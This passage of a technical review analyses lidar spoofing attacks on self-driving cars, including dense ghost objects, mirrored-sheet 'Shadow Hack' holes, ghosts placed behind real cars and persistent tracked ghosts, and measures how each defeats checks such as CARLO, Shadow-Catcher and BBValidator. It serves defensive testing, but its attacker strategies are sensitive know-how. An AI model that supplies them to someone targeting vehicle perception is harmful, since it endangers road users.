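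A stationary car has the most time to check whether an object is real. If a ghost keeps it stopped at a traffic light, the car can collect hundreds of sweeps, consult other sensors and then creep forward slowly enough to stop within a few centimetres. Even a slow check such as ADoPT is fast enough for this attack, provided it still has sweeps from before the ghost appeared.

### Asking another sensor

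A camera can help check the lidar's objects, because a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't put a car in the camera image. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier defence in which the lidar and a stereo camera, which can measure distance, confirm each other's objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* criticises this approach for assuming that the sensors rarely disagree unless someone is attacking. Reflections produce lidar objects with no visible counterpart, and cameras miss real people in darkness or glare. The false alarm rate for disagreement with the camera therefore needs to be measured separately. The car should give more weight to the camera's confirmation that an object exists than to its failure to detect one.

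A second lidar on the same car gives a more direct comparison. Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation against attacks that hide objects. Adding a second and third lidar cut the success rate of attacks that hide vehicles by up to 83%. The driving software they used, Autoware, merges the point clouds before detection, so the extra lidars fill in the missing points.

Merging would not help in the same way against a ghost, because the false points stay in the merged data and the detector may still report them. Before merging, the software should check whether the second lidar's beams pass through the ghost's box. It has to trace those beams from the second lidar's own position, because CARLO's ratios are wrong if some points come from a sensor elsewhere on the car. An attacker would need to hit both lidars at once. In road tests that Capraru and colleagues review, the attacker's beam was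 about 8 cm wide, so one beam would not cover two lidars a metre apart.

Nearby vehicles can supply a view from another direction. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which cars exchange point clouds. For each car, the software marks the ground that an object occupies or hides from view. It then treats only the ground marked for both cars as unsafe. If a real obstacle is in the area both lidars cover but hidden from one car, its location still counts as unsafe because the software marks hidden ground too.

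A test of the software in CARLA, a driving simulator unrelated to CARLO, placed two cars 20 m apart and a spoofed object 8 m in front of one of them. The other car's lidar showed nothing there, so the software removed the object. In another test, an attacker hid a pedestrian between the cars, and the software still marked the pedestrian's position as unsafe.

These results assume that at most one attack occurs at a time, that a spoofer can reach only one lidar, and that the neighbour sends data that has not been falsified. If the neighbour's lidar misses a dark object or its reported position is a metre off, the overlap can exclude a real pedestrian, which is the most important error to avoid. When a neighbour reports empty road, the car can therefore reasonably brake more gently, but it should not ignore the detected object.

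## Testing against a ghost dense enough to block the scene behind it

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the ratio of returns to available beams all rely on the attacker having too few false points to fill in the ghost. With a 200-point ghost near the car, most beams still reach the road, and the checks detect the points those beams return. But many lidars keep only one return per beam, normally the strongest, so an attacker who fills in the ghost also removes the true points behind it, because each false point the lidar accepts replaces one of them.

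### How the evidence disappears

Suppose B beams meet the ghost's box, nothing stands in front of it, and every beam would otherwise return a point from beyond it. If the attacker replaces n of those returns, the point-count ratio s and CARLO's ratio g become

s = n/B

g = (B − n)/B = 1 − s

The table uses the earlier example of a car's box 7 m from KITTI's lidar, which 2,400 beams meet.

| Object | Points in the box | s | g |
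|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 200 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Ghost | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Ghost | 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Ghost | 2,050 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Real car in full view | 2,050 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

With 2,050 points, the ghost has the same s as the real car. Its g is higher only because all the remaining beams reach the road, while some of the beams that pass the real car return nothing. The ghost's g of 0.15 is still unremarkable, since a real car scores about 0.2 when its box is drawn 30 cm too wide.

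The attacker doesn't have to create the shadow separately. If false returns replace the true ones on every beam that crosses the ghost's outline, the lidar records no returns from the road behind it, and the gap has the same shape as a real object's shadow.

No software can distinguish a ghost from a real car if the attacked point cloud is identical to the one the car would have produced, because any program gives the same answer for both. The designers of the checks accept this limit. Hau and colleagues write that if the attacker can match the lidar's point density, "no defense would be viable", and Sun and colleagues concede the same for ghosts of around 1,500 points. After measuring what an attacker can inject, Sato and colleagues warn that defences relying on the attacker's inability to copy a real object may be ineffective, and cite Sun's work as an example.

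Hau's statement is too broad, though, because the argument applies only to a single sweep from one lidar that keeps one return per beam. Earlier sweeps or a second lidar may still show an empty road. Real attacks also fall short of a perfect copy, so it matters how close they have come.

### What attackers have injected so far

The number of injected points means little without knowing their distance from the lidar and how much control the attacker has over them. The first attack, in 2015, injected at least 200 points by relaying the lidar's own pulses, but it could not place an object closer than 20 m. In 2017, Shin and colleagues injected only 10 points but could place them within 12 m of the lidar, which made the attack more dangerous. Sato's team reports 60 points for Cao's 2019 attack, while Hau's team reports up to 100.

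Sun and colleagues spoofed 200 points in 2020. The two ghosts they produced with real hardware had 140 and 47 points. When they added recordings of these ghosts to KITTI scenes, the attack success rate was 98% on PointPillars, 88% on Apollo 5.0 and 75% on PointRCNN.

The next large increase in the number of spoofed points came with *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), an attack that replays recorded objects. Zhang and colleagues report that it can inject up to 4,200 points, with false detection rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a test in which the attacker's and victim's vehicles moved at similar speeds. The longest range was 15 m, and the team aimed the laser by hand.

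Sato and colleagues injected between 6,131 and 7,950 points into a stationary VLP-16's data from 2 to 10 m away. Earlier equipment had managed fewer than 1,000 points outdoors at 8 to 10 m, but theirs lost little over that distance. They attribute the improvement to better optics and electronics. (They list the outdoor light as 70 lux, which is dimmer than most offices, so the figure may be a misprint for a much brighter level.)

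The share of beams the team replaced is more informative than the count. At 2 m indoors, false points replaced 98.5% of the beams across 82.7°. On a VLP-16, only about 450 beams hit the back of a car at 6 m, so the attacker can replace far more beams than the ghost needs. When the team simulated a complete car with the position errors they had measured, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the detector.

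The attack in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, and Zhang and colleagues put the number of false points at 16,000. But a large number of false points doesn't necessarily form a convincing object. Sato's team injected 19,182 into the data of a Livox Horizon, a lidar that varies its firing times, and they landed at random distances. Points scattered this way can blind a vehicle but can't form the shape of a car.

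These counts come from particular sensors, and none of the nine lidars in Sato's study is KITTI's 64-laser model. A KITTI test with a 4,200-point ghost therefore simulates a possible attack on that lidar that nobody in these studies carried out.

### Matching the budget to the range

A ghost needs fewer points the farther it is from the lidar, so any budget of injected points is enough beyond some distance. For three budgets, the table gives the distance at which a real object has about as many points as the attacker can inject. These distances are estimated from Hau's average point counts for KITTI objects, by interpolating between distance bands or, close to the lidar, by applying the inverse-square rule.

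| Point budget | Car | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23 m | 14 m | 13 m |
| 1,000 | 12 m | 6 m | 5 m |
| 4,200 | 5 m | any distance | any distance |

With 200 points, the attacker can roughly match the average KITTI car at 20 to 25 m, which has 208 points. An attacker with 4,200 points has about twice the 2,040 points of an average car at 5 to 10 m, the range where Sun's and Hau's teams placed their ghosts.

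Averages include partly hidden cars, so copying a car in full view takes somewhat more points. The number of beams that meet a car's box falls with the square of distance, from 2,400 at 7 m to 200 at about 24 m, so 200 points can fill every beam only beyond about 24 m. But the attacker can pass the threshold without matching a real car. With the illustrative limit of 0.3 for s, 200 points are enough beyond about 13 m, and 1,000 beyond about 6 m.

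The width of the attack sets a separate limit. Sun's attacker could inject points only within 10°, and at distance r this covers a width of

w = 2r·tan(5°)

A car 1.8 m wide fits within that 10° angle only beyond 10.3 m. At 6 m, the attacker can cover 1.05 m, or 58% of the car's width. If the detector draws a full-size box and the road is open, beams pass through the other 42%, so g can't fall much below 0.4, however many points the attacker has. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide fits from 3.4 m onward, so this limit protects against nearby ghost cars but hardly at all against ghost pedestrians. Sato's team achieved 80°, which removes the limit for cars too.

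### Gaps in ghosts aimed at a moving car

A moving lidar is harder to aim at than one on a bench. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks a lidar from 110 m away and keeps a laser pointed at it. They tested it on a private road against a car driven at up to 60 km/h with a VLP-32C lidar. The false object was a wall at a fixed place ahead of the car.

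The first three columns below give their averages at 60 km/h. The last two are estimates that assume the lidar turned ten times a second and the wall should have filled all 32 rows.

| Distance to the false wall | False points | Angle covered | Share of beams replaced | Apparent width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 50% | 3.0 m |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 48% | 6.4 m |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 55% | 6.2 m |
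| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 61% | 4.6 m |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 64% | 1.7 m |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 54% | 0.4 m |

On these estimates, between a third and a half of the beams still returned true points, compared with 17% when the team attacked a stationary VLP-32C in the earlier study. The wall also shrank from about 6 m wide to less than half a metre as the car approached, whereas a real wall would keep its width. But the estimates are averages, and if the attack filled nearly every beam in some sweeps and few in others, a check that uses only one sweep could still accept the wall.

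Even an imperfect false wall can be dangerous. In a separate test, a small self-driving vehicle running the Autoware software drove towards a false wall at 15 km/h, stopped and stayed there until the attack ended. Its software grouped nearby points into obstacles without using a neural network, so the wall didn't have to resemble any particular object. The team did not test automatic braking at 60 km/h, but they argue that hard braking would be inevitable because the attack was strongest at around the car's braking distance of 20 m.

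Whether the gaps expose a ghost depends on the check used. Suppose false points replace 90% of the true returns, and the missing 10% are scattered at random over a car 7 m from KITTI's lidar.

- CARLO's g is 0.10, about the same as for a real car.
- CARLO's f, the share of the box that is free space, is above 0.99. About 55 beams cross each cell, and the chance that the attacker has blocked all of them is 0.9⁵⁵, or 0.3%.
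- Shadow-Catcher's score hardly changes from the score of a ghost that blocks nothing, because it averages the weights of whatever road points remain.

The ratio f is therefore by far the strictest test of a dense ghost, but CARLO as published would probably never calculate it. CARLO's threshold for g was set using only sparse ghosts, so its first stage would probably classify a dense ghost with a g of 0.10 as real. A developer could add dense ghosts to the training data or calculate f for every nearby object in the vehicle's path, whatever its g.

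Shadow-Catcher has a similar weakness at its second stage. In the earlier example of an object 8 m away, about 1,200 beams would reach the road behind it. If 10% of them still do, they leave about six points in each row, spread over more than 1.5 m. The clustering step needs six points within 0.2 m, so it would find almost no clusters, and Shadow-Catcher would classify the object as real and under attack.

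Assuming that gaps are random favours the defender. When Sato's team used the same equipment to remove points from a VLP-16's data, removal was almost complete in the middle of the affected sector and fell off towards the sides. A ghost in the middle of the sector might have few gaps for f to detect.

### Looking for a second return

A more promising source of evidence is the true echo itself. The false pulse doesn't stop the lidar's own pulse, which continues to the road or wall and comes back. If the lidar reports two returns per beam, a builder could calculate

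h = beams with returns both inside and behind the box / beams with a return inside the box

A real car produces such pairs mainly where a beam catches an edge or passes through glass. At 7 m, the car's outline is about 80 beams wide and 30 high, so about 216 of the 2,400 beams, or 9%, lie on its border. If the lidar still detects the true echoes from behind a ghost, the pairs should occur across the ghost's whole surface, and h could approach 1. Some pairs would still be missing, because the VLP-32C reports two returns only if they are at least a metre apart, and some beams hit the road less than a metre behind the ghost.

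The best evidence that true echoes survive comes from work on jamming, in which an attacker floods the lidar with pulses to hide real objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full waveform, a record of all the light arriving after each shot. The true reflection is still in that record, though usually weaker than the attack pulses. A neural network, PULSAR-Net, labels each part of the waveform as background, true reflection or attack pulse. The software then removes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

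The network also relies on many modern lidars measuring several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so its pulses reach all the active receivers at the same time, while true echoes arrive at different times. Simply deleting the signals the receivers had in common left some attack pulses behind and produced many false positives. In tests with real hardware, the trained network reconstructed 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving.

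Those tests involved hidden vehicles, not ghosts, and they required special access to the sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* notes that most commercial lidars don't provide their raw waveforms. A second return contains much less information than a waveform, but many lidars can already report it.

An attacker who knows about this test can add light but can't easily cancel an echo. The attacker could instead overload the receiver so that it has not recovered when the true echo arrives. This may even happen unintentionally if the road is 5 m behind the false point, because the true echo then arrives only 33 nanoseconds after the false one. The attacker could also send two false pulses per beam to fill both of the returns that the lidar records, but the extra points would form a second surface behind every part of a car's tailgate, which would also be suspicious.

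Simulations can't show how often the true echo survives, because that depends on the receiver's electronics. ATLAS, for example, keeps a second return on only 1% of the beams that a ghost blocks. A 1,000-point ghost would therefore have about ten pairs of returns, fewer than a real car might produce at its edges. A builder has to measure h on the actual lidar, under a controlled attack and on many real cars.

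### Small errors in position and brightness

The false points in Sato's tests were misplaced by about 10 cm within a sweep, whereas a lidar normally measures a flat panel to within a few centimetres. Software can fit a smooth surface to the back of a supposed car and calculate how far the points scatter around it. Extra points make this estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent errors, it is accurate to within about 2%, so 10 cm of scatter would be easy to distinguish from 3 cm. The test suits cars better than pedestrians or bushes, whose surfaces are naturally uneven. It also depends on how precisely the attacker's equipment can time its pulses, because 10 cm of scatter corresponds to a timing error of only two thirds of a nanosecond.

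Some lidars fire several lasers at once, which makes it harder to place false points precisely. On the VLP-32C, which fires two, Sato's team found that false points always came in pairs at the same distance. If one laser of a pair points at the ghost's roof and the other points above it, the attacker can't create a point on the roof without also creating one above it. This pairing hardly matters for a fake wall, but it should leave stray points around a ghost with a more complicated outline.

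Brightness is weaker evidence. Yoshida and colleagues note that attack pulses tend to be stronger and more uniform than real reflections, because they come straight from a laser. A ghost car with the same intensity at its number plate, paint and windows would look odd. Sato's measurements don't show whether an attacker could avoid this, because the team used a bright laser so they could pick out the false points.

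On a lidar that keeps the strongest return, the attacker's pulse must be stronger than the true echo, but this is usually easy to achieve. Reflected light weakens roughly with the square of distance, so a surface 7 m away returns about eight times as much light as the same surface at 20 m. A false pulse as bright as the echo from a normal car at 7 m will usually be stronger than the echo from the road behind it. Strong reflectors such as road signs and number plates are exceptions.

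### Whether denser lidars help

A realistic ghost needs more points on a denser lidar. Halving both the horizontal and vertical steps, for instance, quadruples the number. That helps if an attacker can inject only a fixed number of points, but attackers can sometimes inject more on a denser lidar. Sato's team injected 6,523 points into the 16-laser VLP-16's data and 9,711 into the 32-laser VLP-32C's. The share of beams they replaced within the affected sector fell from 98.5% to 82.9%, so the denser lidar left more gaps, but far fewer than if the number of injected points had stayed the same.

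A test should state both the number of points in the ghost and the share of beams it blocks. The original tests of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher used at most 200 points, as did the test of the Local Objectness Predictor in *Exorcising "Wraith"*. The success rates from these tests don't establish how well the checks work against larger attacks.

To extend those tests, a builder can start with a real car recorded in full view at the distance where the ghost will appear. A car recorded farther away would reproduce the sparse pattern that the checks already detect. The simulation should replace the true return on every beam that the car blocked, then add the measured errors of about 10 cm for each point and 35 cm for the whole ghost. Repeating the test with 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the beams blocked would show where each check stops working. The builder should run it both with gaps scattered at random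 and with gaps concentrated at the sides, because f could detect a ghost with scattered gaps but miss one with gaps at the sides.

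## Testing against fake shadows, hidden placement and persistent ghosts

An attacker who can't inject enough points to fill in a ghost may still be able to change its surroundings. Most of the checks test a sparse ghost using the road behind it, the open space in front of it or the bare road in earlier sweeps, and attackers can interfere with all of these, sometimes without a laser.

### A gap in the road that looks like a car

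*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto et al., 2025) describes an attack called Shadow Hack that injects no points. The attacker covers part of the road with a flat sheet that reflects almost no light back to the lidar. This leaves a hole in the point cloud where the road should be, and some detectors report a car there.

The weakness comes from KITTI's labels. The annotators used camera images as well as lidar data, so they labelled cars that the lidar hardly recorded. Of the 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no lidar points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to infer a car from an empty patch of the right shape.

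Mirrored sheets worked best, because they reflect the pulse away from the sensor. Across five lidars, they removed an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the points that asphalt would have returned. In a simulation with a 64-laser lidar, PointPillars reported a car in every sweep when the sheet was 11 to 21 m away. A version of SECOND did so at about 8 to 23 m, but PointRCNN never did. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, the detectors differ because PointPillars and SECOND divide the scene into cells, so a hole changes their input, whereas PointRCNN starts from individual points, and a hole contains none.

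They then tested a real sheet with a stationary lidar, recording 50 sweeps at each of five distances. PointPillars reported a car in 100% of sweeps at 10 m and 98% at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. SECOND reported one in 98% of sweeps at 10 m and 12% at 20 m, and in none at the other distances.

These rates depend heavily on the training data. PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft ignored the hole, because the labels in those datasets cover only objects with lidar points. Relabelling KITTI by a similar rule made the attack much less effective. The simulations also used a confidence threshold of only 0.1, and a stricter threshold might filter out some of the false cars. The rates also vary with the surroundings. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper from 2024, the same team reported an average success rate of 58% across ten simulated city scenes, with a range of 4% to 100%.

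### BBValidator

The team's defence, BBValidator, counts the points in each detected box and rejects boxes with too few. It can also raise the bottom of the box slightly to exclude points from the road. On 111 sweeps in which the attack had fooled PointPillars, it rejected every false car when it required at least 19 points. With the bottom of the box raised by 5 cm, requiring at least eight points was enough to do the same.

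Adding BBValidator changed PointPillars' average precision on clean KITTI data by less than 0.02 points, even though a minimum of 19 lidar points rejects every car with ten or fewer, about 10% of the labelled cars. The loss probably doesn't appear in the score because KITTI's scoring leaves out cars that are very small in the image or heavily hidden. In a separate test with a camera, Kobayashi and colleagues found that higher minimums sometimes made the lidar detector miss a real car that the camera still found.

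Kobayashi's team did not test an attacker who knows about BBValidator. Such an attacker could add a few false points to the hole. The 38-point ghost that fooled all three of Sun's detectors would pass every minimum they tried, the highest of which was 20. A test based on the ratio s, which compares the points on an object with the beams that could reach it, is much harder to pass. Nearly 1,200 of KITTI's beams meet a car's box at 10 m, so 38 points give an s of 0.03.

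### What an empty region proves

Shadow-Catcher accepts an object if the region behind it is empty. The geometry suggests that it could detect Shadow Hack, although *WIP* argues, without a test, that it can't because the hole already looks like a shadow. The detector draws the false car on top of the hole, while Shadow-Catcher examines the road behind the car. If the false car is 1.54 m tall and its far side is 14 m away, the shadow formula gives a shadow more than 100 m long. A sheet a few metres long leaves nearly all of that road visible.

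This holds only if the shadow region starts at the far side of the box. In *GhostBuster*, the region starts at the near side for a car straight ahead, so it would include the hole. A bigger problem is that the check would seldom apply, because Shadow-Catcher works only within 10 m and PointPillars produced no detections at 9 m or closer in the main simulation.

CARLO should catch the false car. With the box 10 to 14 m away, about 30% of the beams that meet it would hit the sheet and return nothing. The rest would pass over the sheet and land farther away, leaving almost no points inside the box, so g would be close to 1. None of these studies ran this test, but the result follows from the definition of g.

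Software that treats an empty region as evidence of an object is more vulnerable. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu's method for finding hidden objects starts with such regions. You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) rebuilt that method in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* and ran it on 7,481 clean KITTI scenes. It raised false alarms in 4,561 (61%), often because it mistook naturally sparse background for a shadow. Demetriou worked on both papers, so a misreading of the original method is less likely than usual.

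An empty region means only that no light came back to the sensor. A car could be the cause, but so could a mirror or wet asphalt, and a real puddle might fool a KITTI-trained detector. A check that finds no road returns behind an object should therefore treat the result as inconclusive, as it should on a wet road.

A mirrored sheet on the road may also produce points below the road surface, which are a more specific clue. *Seeing is Deceiving* explains that when a beam bounces off a mirror and hits something else, the lidar records the combined distance along the beam's original direction. If a beam bounces off the sheet and hits a truck ahead, the lidar therefore places the point underground. Such points would suggest a mirror, but their absence would prove little, since most of the reflected beams may go into the sky.

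### Removing returns with a laser

An attacker could also try to create an empty region with a laser. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, removed real points from a VLP-16's data across a sector of up to 45°. Their false pulses produced returns that appeared very close to the sensor. The lidar kept these returns instead of the genuine ones because they were stronger, and the software then deleted them as too close to be valid.

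They used this method to hide real objects and did not test whether it could also support a ghost, so we can only infer how it might do so. Removing a whole sector would poorly imitate Shadow Hack's hole, which had visible road all around it. A more plausible use would be to remove the road returns behind a sparse ghost.

Suppose a 60-point ghost stands 7 m ahead and the attacker removes all the other returns in its frustum. As with a sparse ghost on a wet road, CARLO's g falls to zero and Shadow-Catcher finds an empty shadow, so both checks accept the ghost. The attack also removes the road returns that the record of empty space depends on. But s is still 0.025, because it counts missing returns against the object. The attack may be difficult in practice, because the attacker would have to place false points on some beams while removing returns on neighbouring ones.

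Cao and colleagues propose two ways to detect removal. The simpler one sorts the points in a sweep by horizontal angle and raises an alarm if any gap exceeds 1°. It took 7.9 ms per scene, flagged only 0.02% of more than 7,480 clean KITTI scenes, and caught all 3,000 simulated attacks. It made no errors on 686 scenes recorded with a real VLP-16. However, a ghost could hide the gap, since 60 points spread over 10° would be only about 0.17° apart.

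The other check, Fake Shadow Detection, looks for shadows that don't belong to any detected object. It caught 73 of 80 removal attacks but also flagged 14 of 80 clean scenes. A ghost would probably defeat this check as well, because once the detector reports the ghost, the software can attribute the missing road returns to it. Counting the missing road returns in each sector before considering any detected objects would be safer, and a builder already needs to do this for wet roads.

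### Placing the ghost behind a real car

The relocated cars that Sun and colleagues used look wrong partly because nothing in front of them hides the rest of the car. An attacker can fix this by placing the ghost behind a real car. Hallyburton and colleagues call the general method a frustum attack because the false points lie within a real object's frustum, in front of or behind the object.

The attack targets vehicles that also use cameras. A single camera shows a car's direction but not its distance, so a ghost in the same direction as a real car seems to match the image. In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 lidar points, but adding 20 false points about 7 m behind it made the Frustum PointNet detector report the car at the false position.

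The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven detectors, using KITTI scenes. Nearly every real car 15 to 40 m away had at least one combination of distance and point count that produced a false object. This result takes the best of many attempts on each car, so it isn't the success rate of a single attempt. Random clusters of points worked about as well as copied outlines, so the points didn't need to resemble a car.

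To test the defences, the team placed ghosts 5 to 16 m behind real cars. At least 92% of the successful attacks also got past CARLO, and the share was above 99% with six of the seven detectors. Sequential view fusion missed 90.3%. The rebuilt Shadow-Catcher missed between 57.8% (with Frustum PointNet) and 91.0% (with PointPillars).

A simple count shows why CARLO fails. Suppose the real car blocks all 140 beams that would otherwise reach the ghost's box. On a lidar that keeps one return per beam, 20 false points replace 20 of the car's own, leaving 120 points in front of the box, 20 inside and none behind, so the ratio g is zero. The point-count check also fails. It subtracts the 120 blocked beams from the total, which leaves 20 points on 20 beams and gives s a perfect score of 1.

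The check can still find the evidence if it uses the real car's outline, not just the surviving returns, to work out which beams the car blocks. In this example, the car should block all 140 beams, so the 20 points behind it shouldn't exist. A lidar 1.73 m above the road, looking over a 1.5 m car 25 m away, can't detect anything lower than about 1.45 m at 32 m. Windows are an exception, because a beam can pass through the glass and hit another car. But scattered points that seem to come from behind a door or a bumper are suspicious.

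A ghost in front of the real car isn't protected in the same way, because any beam that passes through the ghost hits the car and counts towards g. Hallyburton's tests of the defences didn't include this case. The team did place a ghost in front of a car in a simulated drive with Apollo, which was running without CARLO or any similar check. Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane.

### A similar name for a different attack

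*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* describes an attack that hides real objects instead of creating false ones. The attack divides the view of an object into wedges 1° wide and identifies the ones the detector relies on most. Removing or shifting the points in just those wedges can hide the object. In digital tests on nuScenes, disturbing 20 wedges hid 96.55% of cars, compared with 78.29% and 73.47% for two earlier methods that attacked the centre of the car. For KITTI pedestrians, disturbing three wedges was enough in 97% of cases.

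You et al. point out that the assumptions behind CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 don't carry over to detecting hidden objects. All three start with a detected box, which a successfully hidden object doesn't have.

A ghost check can make real objects easier to hide. In Cao's removal tests, an attack had to cover an average of 3.34° to hide a pedestrian from PointPillars, but only 2.7° once CARLO was added. For cars, the figure fell from 8.77° to 7.98°. When an attack removes most of an object's points, the remainder looks like a sparse ghost, so CARLO rejects an object that the detector had found.

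### Ghosts that stay in view

The published tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT used ghosts that lasted a single sweep. A persistent ghost soon becomes part of the history, and after one second it is in every sweep that ADoPT stores. Only the ghost's first appearance conflicts with the earlier data, so the software has to keep a record of that conflict for as long as it tracks the object.

Ordinary tracking software offers little protection. Hallyburton and colleagues tested a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position and corrects the prediction with each detection. To keep out implausible detections, it accepts one only if

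zᵀQ⁻¹z ≤ τ

where z is the difference between the predicted and detected positions, Q describes the expected uncertainty, and τ is a limit that 99% of genuine detections should meet. For a position in three dimensions, τ is about 11.3. If the uncertainty is 0.5 m in each direction, the filter accepts anything within about 1.7 m of the prediction. The attacker therefore only has to move the ghost smoothly.

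In one case study, the team injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds. The clusters started behind a car 35 m away and moved towards the victim. The filter accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another case study, five clusters of 60 points over one second changed the track of a real car ahead. The software predicted that the car was pulling away, so adaptive cruise control would speed up towards it. These were individual scenes with simulated points, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

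A persistent ghost moves differently depending on whether it is fixed to the road or to the victim's car. If it is fixed to the road, a car approaching at 60 km/h gets 1.67 m closer to it with each sweep, so the attacker has to shorten the delay of the false pulses by about 11 nanoseconds each time. The ghost also has to appear wider and gain points.

A ghost fixed relative to the car is easier to maintain, because its distance and point count stay the same, but it also copies the car's movements. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² for one second, a real vehicle ahead that keeps its speed pulls 1.5 m farther away, while the ghost's distance doesn't change. That difference is well above the 35 cm of jitter that Sato's team measured. In a turn of 10° a second, a ghost 15 m ahead moves sideways at 2.6 m/s, which no car can do. A real car ahead may happen to brake at the same moment, so the software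 would need several such matches before flagging an object as fake. The published checks don't include this test, but it would be easy to add.

### Attacks on moving vehicles

Sustaining an attack on a moving car requires accurate aim, since a 1° error shifts the laser beam by 1.7 m at 100 m. Hallyburton and colleagues moved their false points smoothly along the line of sight, but only with a stationary lidar and a stationary attacker. Against a car driving at about 5 km/h, Cao's team removed at least 90% of a traffic cone's points in 92.7% of cases. In *PhantomLiDAR*, electromagnetic interference hid the attacker's car in 436 of 500 sweeps, but the victim was moving at under 10 km/h and the attacker had to be within 4 m.

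Sato and colleagues used the tracking system from their false-wall attack to hide a target from a car travelling at 60 km/h. This removal attack hid the target in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m away, about its braking distance. A version they developed for lidars that give their pulses a recognisable pattern succeeded every time until the car was 40 m away.

Removal therefore works on more sensors than injection, because the attacker doesn't have to predict each shot. If an empty region alone could make a detector report a car, as it did in Shadow Hack, an attacker might create a ghost even on a lidar that resists injected shapes, though this remains untested. Sato's wall is still the strongest demonstration of a persistent false object at road speed, but the team used it against an older lidar without randomised timing.

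### A ghost that approaches from 25 metres

The checks can support one another, as this example shows. Suppose a car with KITTI's lidar drives at 36 km/h, or 1 m per sweep, along an open road. An attacker with 200 points creates a stationary ghost car 25 m ahead. The beam counts in the table are scaled by the inverse-square rule from the 2,400 beams that meet a car's box at 7 m. A real car in full view is assumed to return points on 85% of the beams that meet its box. At 25 m, only 188 beams meet the ghost's box, so the attacker can use only 188 of the 200 points.

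| Distance | Beams that meet the box | Points on a real car | Ghost's s | Ghost's g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 188 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 m | 294 | 250 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 16 m | 459 | 390 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 13 m | 696 | 590 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10 m | 1,176 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 7 m | 2,400 | 2,040 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Two real cars in Hallyburton's examples had 238 points at 25 m and 492 at 16 m, a little more than the table assumes. At 25 m, the ghost has enough points to look real, but by 7 m it needs about ten times as many. If the software flags objects with g above 0.5 or s below 0.3, it detects the ghost at about 17 m using g and at about 13 m using s.

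The attacker can try to avoid this in several ways, but each leaves different evidence.

| What the attacker does | Checks it can defeat | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the road returns behind the ghost | g, f and Shadow-Catcher | s, and the number of missing road returns |
| Starts the ghost behind a real car | g, f and s | Points on beams that the real car should block |
| Skips the approach and starts at 10 m | Checks that need several sweeps | The record of empty road, and s |
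| Keeps the ghost 25 m ahead of the moving car | g and s | The ghost copies the car's braking and turning |
| Injects 2,000 points at close range | g and s | Gaps that f can detect, and second returns |

Starting the ghost behind a real car helps the attacker only for a while. If the real car is 18 m away, the ghost has to pass through it to get closer than 18 m. Once in front, the ghost is no longer hidden, and beams that pass through it hit the real car. Keeping the ghost 25 m ahead avoids the need for more points but also limits the harm. A car that keeps a two-second gap would slow to 45 km/h, where that gap is 25 m, and then have no reason to slow further.

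The change in s over time is also useful. A black car may have a low s, but its s should be roughly the same at 25 m and 13 m because its point count rises about 3.7 times as it approaches. The ghost's s falls from 1.00 to 0.29. The attacker could avoid this drop by starting with only about 55 points and adding more during the approach to hold s at 0.3, but on an open road g would then be 0.7 from the beginning.

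The hardest case combines these methods. The attacker begins removing road returns before the ghost appears, so the record lists the space as unseen. The ghost then starts with 55 points and gains more at the same rate as a real black car. The software should still be able to tell from the missing road returns that most of its checks are unavailable in that direction, but only s can count against the ghost. With a budget of 200 points, s drops below 0.3 at about 13 m. At 36 km/h, full braking takes just over 6 m, so the software has about seven sweeps to decide. With 1,000 points, s stays above the limit until the ghost is slightly less than 6 m away, and by then the car must already be braking.
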